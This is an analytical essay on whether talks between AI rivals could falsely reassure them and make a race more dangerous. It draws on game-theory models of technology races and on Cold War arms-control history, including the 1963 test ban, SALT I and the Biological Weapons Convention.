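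A company chose to make the pauses, and the experiment's players had only a few pounds at stake, so neither shows much about governments. Officials who would rather risk losing control of AI than lag behind a rival are already incautious, so a joint statement could do little to make them less careful. They could still respond to convincing evidence that their rival had slowed down. In the experiment, players who had just seen their rival choose Safe were less likely to choose Unsafe themselves.

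## Can lower danger per step make a race more dangerous overall?

If each step in a race becomes less dangerous, rivals may take more steps, or bolder ones. Multiplying risks shows how many extra steps would cancel the gain. To predict whether rivals would take those steps, researchers use formal models of what the rivals want, what they know and what choices they have. The rivals in the models below judge the danger correctly, but the same equations can show what happens when rivals believe in a safety gain that isn't real.

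### Two states and a technology they don't fully understand

Stafford and colleagues imagine two states competing to be the first to deploy a powerful technology, such as a swarm of autonomous drones. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state sees the other's level and decides whether to deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one it understands better. If the race is still open at the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

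Below level 3, a deployment can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hits both states. A more powerful version succeeds more often but also causes more disasters. The state with the more powerful version acts first, so it may win before its rival acts. If the two versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides who goes first.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and each state gets −1 after a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how bad it is for one side if the other wins. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is always less bad than a disaster. Stafford and colleagues expect Britain to take few risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, and Russia to take more.

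In their low-enmity example, Stafford and colleagues set *e* to 0.3. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a 25% chance of advancing per period. When a state at level 2 deploys the weaker version, it has a 5% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of harmless failure. With the most powerful version, the chance of harmless failure is 5%, and they vary the chance of disaster. They find three patterns of behaviour, depending on how likely disaster is with the most powerful version.

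| Disaster risk per attempt with the most powerful version | Safest stable behaviour | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they have | 17.1% (at 16% per attempt) |
| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both deploy the most powerful version | 9.4% (at 18% per attempt) |
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if they draw level, both deploy the weaker version | 3.7% |

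Stafford and colleagues plot the total risk, and the percentages in the last column come from solving their example for these values. If safety research cuts the risk per attempt from 22% to 16%, the total risk of disaster more than quadruples, from 3.7% to 17.1%.

Suppose two states have both reached level 2. If both deploy the weaker version, each has an expected loss of about 0.22, on a scale where a disaster counts as 1, because it may lose the race or suffer a disaster. A state that switches to the powerful version goes first and nearly always ends the race at once, so its expected loss is the risk per attempt plus about 0.01. Switching isn't worthwhile when that risk is 22%, but it is at 16%. Once one state has switched, the other does better by switching too.

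Further improvement helps, but not enough to undo the harm. In the example, the most powerful version can't become safer than the weaker one, so even if its disaster risk fell almost to 5%, the total would be a little over 5%, still higher than the 3.7% the states started with.

The 3.7% figure also depends on the rivals settling on the safest of several stable patterns. In another pattern that is stable at 22% per attempt, they deploy the most powerful version once they draw level, and the total risk is about 10%. For rivals stuck in that pattern, cutting the danger per attempt to 16% still increases the total risk, but by less.

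### Friendlier rivals have more to lose

The same improvement has very different effects at different levels of enmity. The table below compares a real cut in the risk per attempt with false reassurance, in which the risk stays at 22% but both states believe it has fallen to 16%. Stafford and colleagues study only real cuts, so the last column extends their model by assuming that the states act on the false belief and never discover the mistake.

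| Enmity | Risk per attempt 22% | Real cut to 16% | Still 22%, but both believe 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 17.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.6 | 23.5% | 17.1% | 23.5% |

At an enmity of 0.6, both states already deploy the most powerful version at every opportunity. Making it safer only helps, and false reassurance changes nothing because the states were not holding back. At 0.3 they were holding back, so reassurance can make them more reckless. False reassurance does more damage than a real safety improvement because it leads to the same reckless behaviour with a more dangerous technology.

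At 0.2, losing matters so little that neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology. But if the risk per attempt fell below about 9.5%, a state that had caught up with its rival would be tempted to deploy early.

In this model, lower enmity never increases the total risk in the safest pattern. But it makes a safety improvement more likely to backfire, because it creates restraint that the improvement can undo. If talks cut enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 and change nothing else, the total risk falls from 23.5% to 3.7%. If they also cut the risk per attempt to 16%, the total falls only to 17.1%, the same as if enmity had stayed at 0.6.

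Stafford and colleagues suggest that it would sometimes be better to wait to share safety research until it makes the technology much safer, or to work on the less powerful version so that states have a reason to prefer it. They don't conclude that states should keep safety research to themselves.

Risk jumps suddenly because the states can choose among only two or three versions, so a small change in danger can switch their behaviour completely. The pace of research is fixed, so racing here means deploying too early, not learning faster. The rise and fall in total risk persists under several changes to the set-up, including a third competitor, a disaster that hurts only the state that caused it, and a top knowledge level that is no longer perfectly safe. However, the paper is a preliminary draft from November 2022, which Fudenberg and Koh were still citing in September 2026.

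### Catching up

Dialogue can also change how far behind a state is, or thinks it is. In the low-enmity example, with a 22% risk per attempt, the total risk is 3.7% while one state trails and 8.7% once it has caught up, because a state that trails badly has little to gain from a gamble and waits.

When enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working, the total risk can instead fall if the laggard catches up. A laggard that stays behind deploys a version it barely understands, because it has no better way to win. The leader may hurry as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Catching up lets the laggard get the same performance from a version it understands better. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* showed a weaker form of this tendency to take more risk when behind.

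Technical openness could reduce the danger from a desperate laggard, or it could turn a state that had given up into a serious competitor. The model can predict either outcome, depending on enmity and on how good the laggard's technology already is.

A state's beliefs about its rival's progress also affect how dangerous a race is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states that are uncertain about each other's capabilities and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, as Trager and colleagues explain, while one that learns it is far behind may concede the race. An honest exchange of information could therefore slow a frightened state without making the technology seem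 safer.

### When two firms race and when they pace

Stafford and colleagues' states decide what to deploy. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* decide how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises behind or ahead of them. Three numbers determine whether they race or pace:

- *g* is the speed of safety progress, as a fraction of a firm's top speed;
- *a* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own capability advances;
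- *b* is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability advances.

A competitor's own progress matters more than its rival's, so *a* is larger than *b*. The theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. If the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the safety threshold, the effective hazard is that rate. If the hazard rate rises with distance above the threshold, the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.

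| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race with two that pace. Racing firms advance 1 − *g* faster. The extra progress raises each firm's profit at rate *a* and the rival's equal progress lowers it at rate *b*, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) to the growth of profits. Racing also exposes both firms to the hazard, but both prefer it if the hazard is smaller than the added growth. An agreement to pace would not last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff whatever the other does.

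If a firm's rival is determined to race, slowing down doesn't slow the rival, so the firm gives up the full (1 − *g*)*a*. If the firm is ahead, it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays on the safety threshold. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than the growth the firm gives up, and this condition sets the upper cutoff.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. They can keep each other pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops, because then neither gains by racing first. Below the lower cutoff this threat doesn't work, because the firms prefer racing to pacing together.

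### What false reassurance does in this model

Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Let the true hazard be 1.2 per unit of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to advance by one unit of capability. Firms that race have about a 70% chance of disaster in each unit of time, and firms that know this will pace.

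Now suppose that a round of talks lowers the believed hazard to 0.8 and a second round lowers it to 0.4, while the true hazard stays at 1.2. Fudenberg and Koh don't study mistaken beliefs, so this case extends their theorem. It assumes that firms act on their beliefs and don't learn that they're wrong.

After the first round, racing has become stable, but pacing is still stable too, so firms that already pace can keep pacing. The second round lowers the belief by the same amount, but this takes it below the lower cutoff, where pacing can no longer last.

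The firms also harm themselves. With a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations, pacing is worth 0.40 for each unit of current profit. Firms that believe the hazard is 0.4 expect 0.417 from racing, about 4% more than from pacing. At the true hazard, racing is worth 0.3125, about 22% less than pacing.

If the hazard really had fallen to 0.4, the firms would be right to expect a gain. But two firms that pace on the safety threshold face no disaster, while a race that continues indefinitely at a constant hazard eventually leads to one. A real improvement in safety would therefore lead both firms to give up a safe path for one that ends in disaster, and by their own calculations they would be better off. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

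False reassurance can end a joint slowdown even if it reaches only one side. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.4 prefers to race whatever its rival does, so it will abandon the slowdown even if its rival still has the correct figure. A government with an accurate estimate could therefore lose the benefits of pacing because of what the other government believed.

#### Faster safety progress

Dialogue could also speed up safety research, for instance by letting the two sides share methods. In this model that raises *g*. If *g* goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6.

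| Believed hazard | Safety speed 0.5 | Safety speed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Only pacing | Only pacing |
| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
| 0.4 | Only racing | Racing or pacing |

Firms that wrongly believe the hazard is 0.4 can pace again, because they now give up less growth by pacing. They might still race, so each firm's expectations about the other matter again.

Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that faster safety progress favours pacing. It makes a race somewhat less dangerous, which alone would encourage racing, but it also shrinks the advantage of exceeding the safe speed, and the second effect is at least as strong. In the model, then, a lower penalty for running ahead of safety encourages racing, while a higher safe speed encourages restraint, though people usually call both "making AI safer".

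The strength of this result depends on whether the hazard is constant. If it is, both cutoffs shrink towards zero as safety progress approaches top speed, so for any given hazard, racing eventually stops being stable. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable however fast safety advances.

#### Hidden capabilities

The argument so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that cheats keeps the lead it built before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh work out the longest delay in detection under which an agreement can still hold.

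Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay, and below the lower one they can't sustain it at all. Between the two, they can sustain it only up to a maximum delay. Solving the condition for sustaining pacing in the same example, with a discount rate of 3 and a safety speed of 0.5, gives the following limits.

| Believed hazard | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|
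| 1 or more | Any |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units of time |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Below 0.5 | None |

Reassurance about the technology makes an agreement harder to keep well before the believed hazard falls to the lower cutoff. When the believed hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the two sides have to detect cheating about seven times as fast to keep the same agreement. Talks that calm both sides without opening their laboratories to inspection could therefore end an agreement that they would have kept if they were more afraid.

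Talks that open the laboratories to outsiders have the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator inside each company, such as METR, could report on internal progress and shorten the delay. But racing remains an equilibrium whatever the length of the delay, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

### Firms that can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, each firm instead chooses when to stop. It advances at a fixed speed until then and can't start again. The danger comes from developing new capability, not from having it, so once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and the profits continue. The aim is to find out how far the technology advances before both firms stop.

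The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit from continuing, because its rival's continued progress would take part of that profit. It therefore stops only when the hazard outweighs even this inflated estimate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that real firms never go beyond that point if they see each other's decisions immediately and each knows that the other is rational. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and prefers to stop too, so neither has a reason to continue. The lower limit is the point at which a firm with no serious rival would stop.

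In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per unit of progress. At the upper limit, a firm's gain from further progress offsets a hazard of exactly 0.8, so the firms stop when the hazard reaches that level. If the hazard is halved at every point, the firms take longer to reach 0.8 and accumulate danger on the way.

| Starting hazard | Where firms stop (upper limit) | Chance of disaster by then |
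|---|---|---|
| 0.2, and the firms know it | 3.5 units | 78% |
| 0.1, and the firms know it | 5.2 units | 83% |
| 0.2, but the firms believe 0.1 | 5.2 units | 97% |

The paper doesn't calculate the chances of disaster, but they follow from its formula. The last row again assumes that the firms never notice their mistake. Halving the danger per step makes a disaster slightly more likely, so the firms more than offset the safety gain even though they understand it perfectly. The same happens at the lower limit, where the total chance of disaster rises from about 44% to 46%. Competition makes both totals much higher, but it doesn't cause the compensation. The firms behave rather like Wilde's drivers, except that they aim for a fixed hazard at the moment they stop, not a fixed total risk.

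Slow information weakens the upper limit. In another example, with a constant hazard of 1, the two firms may race until disaster strikes if news that one has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach the other. With a hazard of 0.6, they may do so if the news takes more than 7 units. As with hidden capabilities, the firms need faster monitoring to hold back when the danger is lower.

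Faster monitoring doesn't always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival of being a fanatic who will never stop. If both plan to stop on an agreed date, each is tempted to keep going briefly to check that the other has stopped, because it would soon find out. When trust is low, improving monitoring initially makes this joint stop impossible. It becomes safe for one firm to stop first only once monitoring is very fast. In their example, this problem arises only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at roughly 7% to 12%. Rivals who distrust each other that deeply are unlikely to be negotiating a joint stop.

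### A race with numbers from an AI forecast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how large these effects would realistically be. In its model, three laboratories each divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chances of winning it.

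When the three laboratories choose separately, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all adopted the one share that was best for all three, they would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance. The slower schedule is safer because developers have accumulated more safety knowledge by the time they reach each new level of capability.

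Gan explains the gap by comparing how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for laboratories to accept it. The three laboratories acting together would require a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, while a laboratory acting alone would require 8.3. Of these 8.3 points, 0.25 reflect ordinary impatience, 0.5 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

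Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the laboratories respond.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share the laboratories choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The laboratories speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. This compensation is partial, as it was in most of the seat-belt studies that found any. In this model, sharing real advances in safety research is clearly worthwhile.

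False reassurance does little harm here. If the laboratories wrongly believe that safety research has become 25% more productive, they raise their research share to 61%. Gan doesn't calculate the resulting risk, but at baseline productivity a 75% share would give a risk of 79%, so the risk at 61% lies between 75% and 79%. The laboratories were already moving so fast that they could hardly become less cautious. Extra research also has limited effect on speed, since halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by only about four months.

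As with enmity, lowering the stakes helps a lot. If a head start improved a laboratory's chances of winning only half as strongly, the research share would drop to 8% and the risk to 49%. That is a bigger reduction than a 50% improvement in safety research would achieve. Restraint by one laboratory helps less. If one slowed to the pace that is best for all three together, the other two would cut their research share only to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026 and concludes that the accord would not slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

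These numbers describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the assumed 50%. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. If the whole period lasted less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest could produce the assumed race. In the model, the laboratories commit to one research share for the whole period, so they can't slow down after an alarming discovery as OpenAI did.

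### Why the models disagree

Restraint in the first two models is all or nothing. Stafford and colleagues' states choose between a weaker and a stronger version, and the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* either can or can't keep an agreement to pace. A change in perceived danger may therefore have no effect unless it crosses a cutoff, but even a small change that crosses it can remove the restraint completely. Gan's laboratories adjust their research shares gradually, so they lose caution a little at a time. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* also adjust gradually, but they continue until the hazard reaches a fixed level, so they go further when the technology is safer.

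Actual AI development has features of both models. OpenAI's training pauses were all-or-nothing, while budgets and staffing for safety work can change by degrees. Choosing between the models would require evidence about how developers respond to new estimates of danger, and so far there is very little.

The models' results are more consistent about which rivals reassurance can harm. It does the most damage to rivals who are holding back but think the danger barely justifies it. It has little effect on bitter enemies or on companies already close to top speed. The argument against dialogue therefore becomes stronger if relations between China and the United States improve and both begin to slow down, as supporters of dialogue hope.

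The calculations with mistaken beliefs assume that rivals learn nothing until a disaster ends the race, which probably exaggerates the harm. Real developers can have smaller accidents first and learn from them. OpenAI, for example, revised its view of the danger within weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. How much protection this offers depends on whether people can survive the first serious accident and recognise it as a warning.

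## Did arms control talks lull the Cold War rivals?

The worry that talks give false comfort is much older than AI. During the Cold War, American critics of arms control feared that agreements with the Soviet Union would make their country feel safe enough to neglect its defences. The two countries signed many agreements, and historians now have fairly good counts of the weapons each side built and tested, so the critics' fears can be compared with what happened.

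### What the critics feared

In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, reviewed a treaty that would ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists several technical drawbacks, but the chiefs' most serious reservations came from "fear of a euphoria in the West". They recommended ratification even though they thought Americans and their allies might gradually become less watchful and less willing to pay for defence.

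General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, opposed the treaty. According to Time's *Of Treaties & Togas*, a senator who had heard Power's secret testimony said the general doubted that the United States "can or would maintain" its nuclear superiority under the ban. The doubt about whether it "would" describes the lulling effect, because it concerns the country's will rather than its technical ability.

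Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, gave the best-known version of the lulling argument in 1983. Lewis (2009), in *The Lulling Effect of Arms Control*, quotes him as saying that democracies "will not sacrifice to protect their security" unless they sense danger, and that every appearance of cooperation with Moscow weakened that sense. On this view, voters who felt safe would stop supporting military budgets, while Soviet leaders, who didn't depend on voters, could go on arming. *Democracy and Arms Control*, in the Claremont Review of Books, similarly blames "the dynamics of democracy" for two decades of treaties that it argues favoured the Soviet side.

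People still made this argument after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021) writes that the United States cut its arsenal under various treaties and often failed to modernise what was left, while Moscow kept deploying better weapons and broke or got round the rules. The National Institute for Public Policy, which published the essay, generally favours a stronger American nuclear force.

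Some sceptics thought arms control had little effect either way. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency for much of the 1980s, argued in a later book that agreements had not made the country much safer or put it in much more danger. *Good Sense, Bad Delivery* (1990), a review in Reason that agrees with him, explains that the two countries competed in arms because they were in political conflict, so a treaty about arms could not change much. If Adelman was right, agreements should have done little to lull the rivals or to put them on guard.

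### Did the United States spend less?

*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) tests common claims about arms control against the history of particular agreements. Sean Lynn-Jones's chapter compares the lulling effect with a stimulating effect, in which an agreement leads a country to arm more. A review in *Foreign Affairs* said the book's evidence did not show that agreements had lulled the United States into spending less on defence, but "quite the contrary."

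The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the study, which might suggest a bias in favour of arms control. But Adelman, the agency's director when the book came out, had little enthusiasm for arms control.

The reviewer's verdict is about spending, which changes for many reasons. American military budgets rose after 1965 because of the war in Vietnam and fell in the early 1970s as the troops came home, so any estimate of how the treaties of 1963 and 1972 affected spending has to account for the war. Spending also may not show the kind of inattention that worried the Joint Chiefs, because a country can buy more missiles than ever and still fail to notice that its rival is cheating.

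A rise in spending doesn't rule out that some people felt reassured, either. Leaders who expect a treaty to make the public complacent may promise new weapons in advance to compensate, so the budget would grow while the public relaxed. Something close to this happened in 1963.

### The test ban of 1963

The Joint Chiefs attached four conditions, which they called safeguards, to their support for the treaty. The United States should

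- run "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground test programmes;
- keep its weapons laboratories modern and attractive to good scientists;
- stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere at short notice;
- get better at detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The Senate wanted to know that the government would meet these conditions. President John F. Kennedy gave Senate leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter, which helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and with him the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009). The vote was 80 to 19. The treaty needed 66 votes, so it had 14 to spare, and nobody can say how many of the 80 depended on the safeguards.

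The government also promoted the treaty as a way to stay ahead. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the ban might even increase American superiority because the United States was better at underground testing. He privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both countries should keep expanding their forces. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) records a speaker in the Senate debate repeating an assurance that the government would maintain its superiority through intensive underground testing.

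These totals compare nuclear tests in the seven years through 1963 with those in the next seven. They come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a table in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

| | 1957–1963 | 1964–1970 |
|---|---|---|
| American tests | 262 | 314 |
| of which underground | 130 | 314 |
| Soviet tests | 188 | 110 |
| of which underground | 2 | 110 |

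American testing rose by a fifth and Soviet testing fell by about two-fifths, so together the two countries carried out 6% fewer tests than before. The comparison is rough, since neither country tested between late 1958 and the autumn of 1961, and both then rushed to catch up. Over the whole Cold War, about two-thirds of American and Soviet tests took place after 1963, according to the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. But testing went on for more years after the treaty than before it, so that share reflects how long testing lasted more than how the treaty affected its pace.

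The timing of the American underground tests matters more. The United States carried out 10 in 1961, 57 in 1962 and 43 in 1963, then averaged 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. It had reached its later pace before anyone signed the treaty, so the safeguards may have sustained that pace but did not create it.

#### Who felt safer?

The treaty did not noticeably reassure the people who decided how much to test. The Joint Chiefs supported it while warning against euphoria, and Kennedy promised tests to win votes for it. Bargaining explains the American testing programme much better than a false belief that nuclear weapons had become less dangerous.

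Many people outside the government had less to fear after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public in the 1950s, and the treaty ended most of it, although some underground explosions still leaked. Protest against nuclear weapons then faded in the United States. The treaty was probably only one cause, because the Vietnam War also drew activists away.

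The National Security Archive, a Washington group that collects declassified documents, calls the 1963 partial nuclear test ban a public-health success, but says it also made it easier for the superpowers to develop weapons because underground tests became routine. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, said that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets.

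The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the nearest Cold War parallel to the argument against AI dialogue. By banning tests above ground, it removed the part of the nuclear danger that people noticed most. Opposition then weakened, and weapons development continued. But the relief about fallout was largely justified, so any false reassurance would have to have been about the arms race itself. There is also little reason to think that governments would have built fewer weapons without the treaty, and they might well have tested above ground as well as below it. The stronger criticism is that the partial ban reduced public pressure for a complete one, which negotiators had failed to agree on because they couldn't settle how to monitor underground tests. It is impossible to know whether that pressure would have overcome the disagreement.

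The Joint Chiefs' third safeguard, readiness for atmospheric tests, weakened over time. In 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced the requirement to a basic capability, and in 1993 Congress barred spending on it. Someone who thinks arms control lulled the United States could see this as the slow loss of vigilance that the officers predicted, but the Congressional Research Service says Ford made his decision because underground tests had made atmospheric ones less useful and staying ready was expensive.

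### SALT I and the warheads it didn't count

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for defending against long-range missiles, with up to 100 launchers at each. The other, an interim agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles.

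A launcher is a silo or a submarine tube, and the agreement did not limit how many warheads the missile inside could carry. Engineers had recently learned to fit one missile with several warheads, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), and aim each at a different target. A country could therefore multiply the targets it could hit without building another launcher.

The main American conversions by the later 1970s show how much room this left. The count below is based on one target per older missile and ten warheads per Poseidon, a typical load, although a Poseidon could carry more.

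| New missile | Launchers | Targets before | Warheads per new missile | Targets after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (land) | 550 | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | 496 | 10 | 4,960 |
| Together | 1,046 | 1,046 | | 6,610 |

In the table, the number of launchers stays the same while the number of targets grows more than sixfold. With bombers and single-warhead missiles included, the American strategic force grew from roughly 5,700 warheads in 1972 to more than 9,000 by the end of the decade, and the Soviet force grew from roughly 2,500 to at least 5,000. Published estimates vary with the rules for counting bomber weapons, but all show a large rise on both sides.

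#### Did the agreement cause the rise?

The United States first flew a missile with MIRVs in 1968. It deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and Poseidon in 1971, before the SALT negotiators reached an agreement. The Soviet Union was several years behind, testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in the mid-1970s. The American programme can't have started because the agreement reassured anyone, and the Soviet Union had an obvious reason to catch up.

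Reassurance should, if anything, have reduced the demand for MIRVs. One of their main purposes was to overwhelm missile defences, which the ABM Treaty had just limited to almost nothing. Trusting the treaty could have led American planners to decide they needed fewer warheads, but they went on with the conversions.

The launcher limits may have influenced which weapons both sides bought. A defence ministry that can't add silos still has a budget, and an extra warhead is worth more when launchers are scarce. The ministry can therefore shift spending from more missiles to better ones even if nobody's opinion of the danger has changed.

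Domestic bargaining added to the pressure. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, told Congress in 1972 that he could support the agreements only if it also paid for new strategic weapons, including a missile submarine and a bomber. Cameron describes this as a regular pattern, in which successive administrations used improvements in the nuclear force to win over sceptical hawks at home and convince allies that the United States could still defend them. *The Revolution That Failed*, the Arms Control Association's review of Brendan Green's history of the period, also describes domestic political and economic interests as obstacles to stronger agreements.

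Arms control talks can encourage governments to build weapons while negotiations are still under way. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, defends negotiated agreements but concedes that governments often use them to justify new weapons as bargaining chips, which a government builds or threatens to build so that it has something to give up. If the other side doesn't offer enough in return, the government goes ahead with the weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* questions how much spending on such weapons helped to win agreements, including the ABM Treaty.

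Some Americans were reassured about Soviet plans. Trachtenberg quotes a former senior official who expected the Soviet Union to have "little excuse" to keep building missile sites once each side could reliably retaliate. By unclassified estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew faster after the ABM Treaty. The official's forecast was wrong, and a government that relied on it would have prepared too little. But the United States was adding thousands of warheads during the same years, so the mistake did not stop the American build-up.

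Claremont Review of Books makes the narrower complaint that SALT kept the United States from deploying a flexible force that could strike military targets in a limited war. The increase in warheads doesn't refute this, since a country can have plenty of weapons of the wrong kind, but it does make it hard to argue that the talks made Americans complacent.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of arms control, raised a different objection in 1985. Cameron reports that Schelling thought the talks had gone wrong after 1972 because they dealt with numbers of weapons and neglected technology, such as accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads per target. Advances in such technology could make a surprise attack more tempting and so endanger both sides. AI agreements could fail in the same way, for instance by limiting the size of training runs while developers found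 ways to get more capability from each one.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The best evidence for lulling comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke almost immediately. The convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. In about 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly developed weapons. At their height, Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people.

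In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. For years, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

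The United States had no comparable programme during this period, but it had not given up biological weapons because of a treaty. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, more than two years before the convention, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The case therefore supports Perle's prediction less than it seems to, even though the United States disarmed while the Soviet Union cheated. The United States may have watched Soviet laboratories less closely than it would have without the convention, but American officials accused Moscow of a possible violation soon after they learned about Sverdlovsk.

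The Soviet side seems to have been too suspicious rather than too trusting. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had assumed that the Americans were running a secret programme. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. This is one participant's account, and Soviet leaders may also have wanted an advantage in a field they knew the Americans had left. But if he is right about the mood inside the programme, the signed promise did not reassure the people building the weapons, who wrongly believed that the Americans were cheating.

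The Sverdlovsk deaths resemble an AI accident more closely than anything in the missile race does, because the programme killed citizens of the country that ran it. The Soviet government knew about the danger to its own people but continued the work for another decade.

#### An argument against inspections

Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. Lewis notes that Bob Joseph, an American official, used the lulling argument against their draft protocol, and thinks the consequences were disastrous. The United States rejected the draft in 2001.

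Fear of false comfort is an odd but not absurd reason to oppose a measure for catching cheats. Biological weapons work can fit in a small laboratory that also has peaceful uses. If inspectors would miss most hidden programmes, a clean report would deserve little confidence, like a pass from an AI test that misses most dangerous systems, and governments might trust it too much. The remedy could be stricter inspections or none. Having none makes sense only if governments would stay more alert without them, but the Soviet programme had gone largely unexposed for 17 years under a treaty that had no inspections.

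### When scientists spread alarm

Talks between rivals made at least one technology, missile defence, seem more dangerous. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes how American and Soviet scientists discussed it at unofficial meetings, including the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued in a paper that missile defences would feed the arms race.

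A missile defence can lead a rival to build more missiles. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each relies on being able to hit back. If one builds a defence that stops half of the incoming missiles, the other needs 200 to get 100 through, so it builds 100 more.

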